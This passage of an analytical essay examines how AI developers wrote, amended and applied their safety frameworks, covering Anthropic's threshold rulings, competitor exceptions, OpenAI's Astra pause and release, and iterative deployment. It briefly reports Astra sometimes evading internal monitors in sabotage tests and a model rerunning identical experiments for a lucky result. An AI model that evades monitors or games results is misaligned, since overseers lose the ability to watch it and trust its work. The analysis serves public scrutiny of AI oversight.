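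*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reproduces a comment in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, raised the possibility of groupthink and "professional/social pressure". Staff surveyed about a model know that their employer wants to release it, and many of them have worked on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but he objected to the company assessing its own model.

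METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic probably reached the right answer, but the survey could easily have produced the same result if that answer had been wrong.

This is also not a clear case of cover, because little depended on the ruling. Anthropic already had the required security in place. When it released Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, so that complying would no longer require fine judgments about the threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6. If the survey had gone the other way, Anthropic could probably still have released the model, as long as its written case was convincing.

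### From a score to an officer's judgment

Anthropic relied on personal judgment even more for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its new policy by then set a different threshold, which a model would cross if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic no longer based its decision on the research tasks because recent models had passed nearly all of them.

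Anthropic did run another survey, in which one of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50 percent chance of becoming one with three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had for Opus 4.6, but did not hold one.

| Model | Score on research tasks (mark: 0.6) | Staff who thought the model could replace a junior researcher | Main basis for ruling the threshold out |
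|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 0.355 | 0 of 4 | Test scores |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 0.604 | 0 of 18 | Test scores, survey and staff impressions |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 0.612 | 0 of 16 after follow-up; 5 gave a higher answer at first | Survey and staff impressions |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 0.65 | 1 of 18, plus 4 who saw a 50% chance within three months | Judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer |

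Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving across many tests. The pace had risen to between 1.9 and 4.3 times its earlier level, depending on where Anthropic placed the start of the change. A steady pace would have been good evidence that AI was not speeding up its own development, but Anthropic attributed the increase to causes other than AI doing research.

The main reason for the ruling was a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. Anthropic admitted that it was difficult to show outsiders the basis for this judgment and offered examples of the model's failures instead. In one, the model ran about 160 further experiments at the end of a task, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. These examples are evidence that the model lacked a good researcher's judgment. But Anthropic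 picked them to illustrate a conclusion, and a reader can't tell how many successes would have changed the officer's mind. Later in 2026, Anthropic still rated this risk as low for Mythos 5.1 and said that model was well below the level of Anthropic's human researchers.

Anthropic's wording was vague partly because it lacked a suitable test. Its models had passed its tests with fixed marks, and it had no harder test that resembled a researcher's whole job. It had a similar problem with its threshold for a model that could raise a second-tier state biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 card that it had only a limited understanding of what such a programme needs, partly because much of the information is restricted, and that it could not rule the threshold out as clearly as it would like. Better drafting could not have supplied the missing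 knowledge, but it could have specified in advance what Anthropic would do once its tests stopped giving clear answers.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

A company that accepts that its model has crossed a threshold may still have an escape clause that depends on what its competitors do. METR's 2023 proposal made such a clause embarrassing to use, because the developer would have had to admit that its scaling was no longer safe. Outsiders would have learned from the admission that something was wrong.

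Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, had a very narrow exception. Williams and Freund report that the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. The exception in the second version, from 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protections. The rival no longer had to be malicious, no catastrophe had to be near, and Anthropic could act on a forecast that the rival would soon pass a threshold.

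To use the broader clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. But the clause was in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, many readers took the company's promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them.

Before the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped that promise, Anthropic started from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from a lower level and plans to adopt some stronger safeguards only if others do, or if it has a clear lead. If it goes ahead partly because its model adds little to existing risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report that explains why.

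OpenAI added its exception in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus took the clause as a sign that none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone".

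These critics say little about the conditions OpenAI attached, such as public acknowledgement, which make the clause tighter than "we may adjust our requirements" suggests. However, OpenAI itself decides whether an adjustment would "meaningfully" increase the overall risk.

Meta built the comparison with rivals' models into the threshold itself. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, a model reached the threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had described. Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a particular weapon. If Meta then finishes an equally dangerous model, that model would not uniquely enable the attack. On a literal reading, it would not reach the threshold, so Meta would not need to invoke an exception or announce anything.

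The second version of Google DeepMind's framework had no such provision. The third, published in September 2025, allowed the company to consider how much risk a model would add relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Stelling and colleagues marked the company down for this, and for promising to weigh the risk "holistically" without specifying a method.

All these provisions except Anthropic's first one restrain the first company to reach a dangerous capability much more than they restrain the companies that follow. If a forecast about a rival is enough to trigger the exception, as it was in Anthropic's 2024 version, even the leader may be able to use it. Two companies at about the same level could then each cite the other to justify using it.

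### How small exceptions compound

Comparisons with rivals can also raise the permitted level of risk step by step. Suppose that each new release may carry up to a tenth more risk than the riskiest model already on the market. The first release under this rule may carry 1.1 times the original risk. That model then becomes the standard of comparison, so the next may carry 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21 times. After *n* releases,

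permitted risk = original risk × 1.1ⁿ.

The limit more than doubles by the eighth release and reaches 2.6 times the original by the tenth. Yet every company can truthfully report that it went only 10% beyond what was already available.

No company has published a rule with this number, and the calculation assumes that each company uses its full allowance. The result depends on the standard of comparison moving. If every release could be at most a tenth riskier than the riskiest model on the market on one fixed date, the limit would stay at 1.1 times that model's risk however many releases followed. OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed comparison date, 2021, but its exception for competitors moves with the market.

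OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's would stop the compounding if the two models were equally capable, but they may not be. A much more capable model with slightly better safeguards could still be more dangerous, and the next company could then use that model as its baseline.

Even a rule that forbids a company from exceeding its rival's level of risk can let risk rise through error. A company sees its own test results but has to estimate its rival's risk from outside. If it overestimates that risk by a tenth and releases a model to match the estimate, it raises the real level by a tenth while believing that it stayed within the limit. Companies that want to release a model have a reason to overestimate a rival's risk more often than they underestimate it.

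### The companies' reply

Companies have a serious argument for these exceptions. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so one company that keeps to a fixed standard may protect nobody. If it stops development, customers and staff may move to a less careful competitor, which then takes the lead. Anthropic has argued that it would also lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, has made a similar point about thresholds that stay fixed while competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

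An example with invented numbers shows why this can be right. Suppose a rival's model carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a careful company's model would add half a percentage point. Holding back keeps the total at 10 percent instead of 10.5. But if releasing the model let the company stay at the frontier and develop protections that cut the rival's risk by two points, the total would fall to 8.5 percent.

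The conclusion depends on the two points, which nobody knows how to measure, and the company that estimates them profits from the release. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasoning about competition, warn that an escape clause creates an incentive to argue that the added risk is small even when it isn't. Every company can also use the same reasoning. If ten companies each add half a point because a rival has already created most of the danger, together they add five points, though each can describe its own share as minor.

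A company may be right that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but that argument justifies a release better than it justifies silence about it. Announcing that it has set its standard aside is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and gives governments and competitors a chance to respond. METR's original clause kept that warning, which is lost if a threshold stops applying once a rival has crossed it. Drafting an exception that preserves the warning is a separate problem. OpenAI's costly pause over Astra in 2026 shows that a company can write itself an exception for competitors and still hold back its own models. But when a company goes ahead under such an exception, outsiders cannot tell from the text whether the rival changed the company's decision or only gave it an excuse.

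## Changing the policy when it starts to bind

Outsiders can at least read an escape clause and object to it before a company uses it. But every company with a safety framework can also amend it, adding a new exception once the company knows which one it needs. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides on both changes to the framework and launches, although the board can reverse those decisions.

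A promise restrains a company only if getting out of it costs more than keeping it. Suppose that delaying a model by six weeks would cost $60 million in sales, and that openly breaking a published policy would cost $100 million in lost trust. The company waits. But if it can amend the policy shortly before launch, and only a few specialists notice, the lost trust might cost $10 million. The company then amends the policy, launches on time and states truthfully that the release complied with the policy in force. In general, it keeps its original promise only if

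cost of delay < the smaller of (cost of an open breach, cost of an amendment).

Precise wording makes a breach more damaging to a company, because anyone can see it. It also makes the company more tempted to amend the commitment, because it can't reinterpret precise wording as easily as a vague promise.

Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns, so even a company that began with safety in mind would have to act like a profit maximiser to keep its funding. In terms of the inequality, the loss from delay grows with each generation of models, while the loss from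 amending the policy stays small unless outsiders are watching for changes.

Yet companies need to be able to amend their policies. They wrote the first ones before the models they covered existed, and Anthropic's models later passed nearly all of the research tasks meant to show that they were far from a threshold. If a company could never revise its tests, they would soon become useless.

### Telling learning from retreat

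Four features of a policy change help show whether a company is applying what it has learned or retreating from its commitment: the timing, the company's stated reasons, whether the change tightens or loosens the requirement, and whether it applies to a model the company has already built.

A policy change just before a launch is suspicious and deserves close examination, but its timing is a poor reason to condemn it, because honest revisions are also common then. A company learns most about a safeguard when it first has to install it, usually in the weeks before it releases the model that needs it.

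A company that changes a policy because it has learned something can say what it learned, for example that attackers can defeat a required safeguard within an hour. Outsiders can then check whether the change follows from the finding. Competition and the cost of waiting may also be good reasons for a change, but they are not evidence that the old requirement was mistaken. The company usually had competitors and expected waiting to be expensive when it made the promise.

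Loosening a requirement can be justified. But if a company doesn't know whether its requirements are too strict or too lax, new evidence should lead it to tighten them about as often as it loosens them. The chance of loosening them five times in a row would then be about 1 in 32. This assumes the company had no reason to start out too strict. A company that sets a cautious requirement because it has no data should expect to relax it later, and announcing that plan at the start can make a run of such changes much more believable.

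The most informative feature of a change is often whether it applies to the model that prompted it. Suppose a policy forbids the release of any model that scores above 65 on a test of dangerous skills. A new model scores 70, and the company raises the limit to 75. If the higher limit applies only to later models, the company still has to hold this one back, and accepting that delay shows that it believes in the new limit. If the change applies at once, outsiders can't tell whether the company raised the limit because of new evidence about danger or because of the score of 70.

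### Three changes in 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3, its third level of protection. ASL-3 includes security against theft of the model's weights, but version 2.2 no longer required that security to stop employees who had, or could get, access to systems that process the weights.

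Anthropic presented the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that outsiders didn't know how many employees had such access. If only a handful did, the exemption would be small, but if most of the research staff did, it could be large. That month, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 commitment to define its fourth level of protection before training a model that needed the third. It released Opus 4 without fully defining that level.

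This amendment is suspicious because it loosened the requirement that the launch was about to trigger, for a model that already existed. The date alone is weak evidence, because Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in about 34 months. If the eight amendments had fallen on random days, the chance of one landing in the eight days before any given launch would have been about 6 percent, and the chance of this happening before at least one of ten launches would have been close to even.

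Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for the change. Preventing theft by people who legitimately work with the weights is extremely difficult, and the company may have discovered only when implementing ASL-3 that its old wording promised more than it had intended. But it could have launched under the old text and admitted that it fell short on insiders. Readers could then have judged how much the breach mattered.

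xAI's change was smaller on the page. In a draft framework of February 2025, the company wrote that it "would" temporarily shut down a system if letting it run materially and unjustifiably raised the likelihood of a catastrophe. In the version of August 2025 it wrote that it "may" do so. In xAI's defence, it had labelled the first text a draft, and people expect drafts to change. It had also released its Grok 4 model in July, between the two versions, so the weaker wording was not a condition of that launch. The change is a clear case of loosening, but there is little to suggest that a particular model prompted it.

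Google DeepMind revised its framework to cover more dangers but weakened its promise to hold a model back. Between version 2.0, from February 2025, and version 3.0, from September, it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also paid more attention to models that might resist human control, and to the risks of using powerful models inside the company. In the same revision, it allowed itself to weigh a model's risk against the risk from competitors' models. A company can truthfully announce such a revision as an expansion, because it does cover more dangers, even though the commitment is weaker.

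### A review of the industry's promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an outside review, graded nine leading AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. In July 2026 NPR carried WBUR's item on it, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew. They graded against fixed standards instead of ranking the companies, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, it used indicators developed by SaferAI, but its own panel did the scoring.

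No company earned more than a C+ overall. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published one. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. According to its reviewers, Anthropic now promised only to consider a pause, on conditions that depended on competitors, and Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

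Anyone can check these findings about the direction of the changes, because the companies published both the old and the new texts. That is also why WBUR's description of companies that had "quietly" backed away is only partly fair. The claim about consequences has weaker support. The institute attributes the view that the retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" to "reviewers" in its summary, but in its detailed findings the phrase comes from one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic.

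The panel was not a neutral sample of expert opinion either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own controls. That objection may be relevant to Mistral's grade, but it is no defence for the four companies that weakened their promises.

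The reviewers mainly judged whether a promise had become weaker. They did not assess, for each change, whether the company had learned something that justified it. The institute also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all recently endorsed the option of a pause, though none had committed to pausing first. They endorsed it only if several companies in several countries stopped together on terms that each could verify.

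### OpenAI and Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down some of its work without waiting for anyone else. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of test results and expert advice.

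A model reaches that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

The framework in force dated from April 2025. For a model at the Critical level, it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". No such standard existed. OpenAI had described security controls and sample safeguards only for the lower High level. It had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra's results came in.

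OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of new, stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the weights. The framework can be read as allowing this in two ways. The duty to halt may begin only when OpenAI finds that a model has reached the threshold, and "cannot rule out" is not such a finding. Alternatively, the halt may end as soon as OpenAI has "specified" a standard, which it can do by writing one. But the framework also called for extra safeguards during development even if OpenAI only forecast that a model would reach Critical, so the company could not have carried on as before while it waited for conclusive tests.

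Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause and the hold on its largest planned run. A significant number of Astra workloads also remained on hold until they met the new security requirements. Monitoring was adding roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its work on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended).

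OpenAI announced the same day that it would rewrite the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it did so because its models were now approaching or reaching thresholds it had only imagined when it wrote most of the text in 2023. OpenAI also wanted the new version to combine safeguards for training and release, because it now saw more danger in developing and testing powerful models internally.

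Outside reaction was mostly favourable. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate but said its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify alignment internally. He also believed that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, so OpenAI may have had more than one reason to slow down. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that it needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

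OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards already reduced the risk enough for release.

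OpenAI planned to limit access to the most advanced cyber features, and the first users were to include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The model itself went to the general public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, announced the release of GPT-6 Astra and called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. At launch, OpenAI limited its cybersecurity use to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for weaknesses, and blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The release came 27 days after OpenAI first said that it could not rule out the Critical level, and two days after the company confirmed it.

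The revision of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August took longer. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused in August. The company offered initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its practices from research to release. Neither document is the revised Preparedness Framework.

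### Did the threshold cause the delay?

"The Astra pause" was really several pauses, for which OpenAI gave different reasons.

| Work that OpenAI paused in July and August | Reason it gave | When the work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | Case by case over the following weeks |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Securing research environments and widening monitoring | After two weeks |
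| Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Possible Critical cyber capability | As each workload met the requirements |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | A safer training environment and more evidence of alignment | 28 August |

Only the pause on non-compliant Astra work clearly follows from the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company imposed strict controls after the Hugging Face incident, and "soon after" determined that Astra might reach Critical. Axios reported that, earlier in the week of the first announcement, an OpenAI engineer had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

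Given OpenAI's own explanations, outsiders can't credit the threshold with the whole delay. On 18 August the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later a spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. Both statements can be true, since a company may have several reasons for one decision.

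The threshold did change some things. On 7 August, because of its finding about Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of the model with tools. It also applied its strictest security to Astra workloads and publicly designated the model Critical, knowing that the label would bring requirements and scrutiny. The hold on the largest run went beyond the framework in one respect. The Critical thresholds measure what a model can do, but OpenAI was also waiting for evidence of how its models would behave.

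### Judging Astra by the tests for cover

OpenAI fixed the wording of the threshold more than a year before it saw Astra's results, and that wording could have forbidden the company's plans. The definition refers to flaws in "many" protected systems and to exploits "of all severity levels", while the expert tests that OpenAI described concerned one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that two systems do not count as "many", but it applied the wording against its interest in a quick launch.

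A commercial motive may also explain that. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and a reputation for exceptional hacking skill may attract customers. In November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which appears on its *Safety* news page as a product for cybersecurity agents. Still, OpenAI could have advertised Astra's skill without declaring that Astra met a threshold tied to a halt in development, so the commercial motive explains the publicity better than it explains the pauses.

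The release does worse on the same tests. OpenAI had promised not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it had set no pass mark for safeguards at the Critical level. It decided what was sufficient after it had built the model and tested the protections. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in one set of attempts to get prohibited cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and refusal was only one of several layers of protection, but readers can't tell whether 85 percent would also have been enough, or whether any figure would have stopped the launch.

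Monitoring raises the same problem. OpenAI relied on it as a further safeguard, yet disclosed in its safety overview that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI gave reasons for going ahead, including tests in which Astra was less likely than the older model to violate safety restrictions. These reasons may be good, and a company interested only in cover would probably have left out the bad news. But no rule written beforehand specified how much monitoring a Critical model could evade before OpenAI had to hold it back.

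OpenAI disclosed the possible Critical finding within a day of reaching it, and explained before the launch why it considered the safeguards sufficient. But outsiders have no record from before the tests of what safeguards would have counted as insufficient.

So the pauses were not cover, because a threshold that OpenAI had written in advance contributed to real and expensive restrictions. The release may also have been right. But OpenAI did not set the standard for compliance until it needed one, so its statement that it complied with the framework adds little to the evidence it published about the safeguards themselves.

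### What the rewrite could change

OpenAI's rewrite looks fairly good so far on the features that distinguish learning from retreat. The company pointed to specific experience, and the practices it has announced mostly add requirements, such as more monitoring and more evidence before training continues. It applied them to a model it had already built, which matters less when a change makes that model harder to release.

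The explanation that most of the text dated from 2023 is weaker. OpenAI had revised the framework in April 2025 and listed twelve changes. It knew then that it had no standard for Critical models, and it postponed developing one. Although a company can't foresee everything a dangerous model will do, OpenAI could have foreseen that it would need a "Critical standard", because its own rule required one.

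OpenAI now also has a strong reason to change the halt itself. Astra's successors will probably be at least as good at hacking, so nearly every new flagship model will meet the same threshold, and OpenAI could not carry out its plans if it halted development each time. It could state which safeguards allow work on a Critical model to continue and which test results would stop it again. It could also raise the threshold above its current models, or replace the halt with a general promise to manage the risk. All three changes would let development continue, but only the first would commit OpenAI to stopping if the next model failed a test.

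## Iterative deployment as a reason for release

Safety frameworks cover a few extreme dangers, and many releases never come near their thresholds. For those releases, OpenAI relies heavily on its principle of iterative deployment. There are good reasons to release systems in steps, but OpenAI has been much clearer about what it gains by releasing a model than about what would make it wait.

### The case for releasing in steps

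Laboratory tests miss failures that appear in ordinary use. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. It concluded that it would have learned far less from research alone.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 10,000. The chance that a trial includes at least one such case is

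1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where *p* is the rate of harm and *n* is the number of people in the trial. With 1,000 people the chance is only about 10 percent, and it takes about 30,000 to raise it to 95 percent. Few companies would recruit that many testers for an update, but a popular chatbot has far more users than that.

Other failures appear only when people give a model work that the tests didn't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI first gave it to a limited group inside the company and monitored it. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, strengthened the safeguards and then restored limited access.

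The principle is also meant to help society adapt. OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI and regulate it "while the stakes are relatively low". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally smarter than humans.) If a company instead developed its systems in secret and then released a very powerful one, everyone might get only one chance to handle it well.

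These arguments are strongest when the company can withdraw a release. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. It could not have done so if the hackers had run their own copies. A developer can also lose this control by accident. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

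Some effects of a release are permanent even if the company withdraws the model. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but points out that ChatGPT acted as a "starting gun" for investment in AI. Switching ChatGPT off a month later would not have stopped the competitors it had set in motion.

### From GPT-2 to the present

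OpenAI's first experiment with iterative deployment was a slow one that began in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses such as fake news, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure it was right.

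In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and named the strategy "staged release". It left time between stages so that people could assess the models and their effects. It also considered that many others could already train a similar system, an early case of the marginal-risk reasoning that companies later wrote into the exceptions to their safety commitments.

A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. By then four research organisations were each studying a different question about GPT-2: how easily it could mislead readers, how extremists might use it, what biases it had, and whether software could detect its output. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* set out a plan to release the full model in a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change this.

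OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that readers rated the credibility of the model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI took the small increase over the August version as a reason to go ahead. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although one partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

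OpenAI spent nine months on the release, asked specific questions and measured some of the answers, but it had not said what credibility score, or how much misuse, would have led it to stop. Its choice of comparison also made the last step look small. The full model scored only 0.19 points above the August version, which was already public, but 0.84 points above the May version.

OpenAI's later statements are broader. In 2023 it wrote that it would "significantly change" its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, but it didn't describe how it would recognise the shift. The 2024 comment paired iterative deployment with the Preparedness Framework, which stated conditions for holding a model back.

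In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argued that if AI progresses continuously, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI accepted that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. In that case, it would look for ways to reduce the risks, and might limit the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed.

The current version allows more explicitly for waiting. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that society has to contend with each new level of AI capability, and that this "requires time". He expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before it proceeds. He doesn't specify how much time society needs, or which problems are serious enough to require waiting.

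### Why almost any release fits

A company learns something from every release, so the prospect of learning is a reason to release every model. It might even learn more from a more dangerous one. The company can make this argument whatever happened after the last release. If nothing went wrong, it can say that the last step was safe and that it is ready for the next. If something did, it can say that it learned something it couldn't have learned in the lab, and that the next model will be better as a result.

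Scott Alexander made a related objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If OpenAI meant its 2023 argument about letting society adjust gradually, he argued, it would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. Instead, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and it was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. In Alexander's view, OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it didn't develop everything in secret and release it all at once.

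The value of waiting depends on whether the company will act on what it learns. Suppose it has released one model and has a stronger one ready. There is a 20 percent chance that both share a flaw that is harmless in the first but disastrous in the second, and three months of public use of the first would reveal it. Releasing a sound second model gains 10 units, releasing a flawed one loses 100, and waiting loses 3.

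| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release the second model now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 | −12 |
| Wait three months, then release it whatever happens | −12 − 3 | −15 |
| Wait three months and hold it back if the flaw appears | 0.8 × 10 − 3 | 5 |

The figures are invented, but the order of the last two plans doesn't depend on them. A company gains nothing from the three months if it would release the second model regardless, but a great deal if it would hold the model back or fix the flaw first. thezvi likewise concludes that releasing in steps is worthwhile only if the developer also uses it "to figure out when to stop".

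Alexander's standard, that companies wait until society has "fully adapted", is too strict to use, because society has arguably not fully adapted even to television. Waiting is also not enough by itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as a cycle of work that society has to carry out, with measures to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. If nobody does this work, society will be little better prepared after a year than after a month.

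### The dispute over GPT-2

In its 2025 post, OpenAI also reinterpreted its caution in 2019. It linked the decision to withhold GPT-2 to a view it had since abandoned, that AI would leap suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI wrote that people who hold that view treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and that nobody had based the decision on a sudden leap. He also feared that the company's new account shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay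 a model would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers".

The documents support Brundage on the history. The 2019 announcement was about spam and fake news and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. In a March 2024 comment, OpenAI presented the staged release as a success, saying it had watched for misuse, seen no significant effects and so gained the confidence to publish the weights. A year later, OpenAI used the same release as an example of excessive caution.

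His charge about the burden of proof is harder to settle. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and in his 2026 principles Altman promises to err on the side of caution and relax constraints as evidence accumulates. Those passages put the burden on whoever wants to release. But Altman also calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. OpenAI's published principles therefore contain both attitudes, and it can cite whichever suits a given decision. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that the 2025 post gave the impression of "offering potential future justifications" for actions that might not fit the company's earlier safety standards.

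Brundage was defending his own work, and not all his former colleagues draw the same lesson from it. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, later warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, in remarks that Simon Willison quoted. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI couldn't have known that in February 2019. Because it couldn't have recalled the weights after publishing them, it was reasonable to wait a few months to find out.

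### The GPT-4o update

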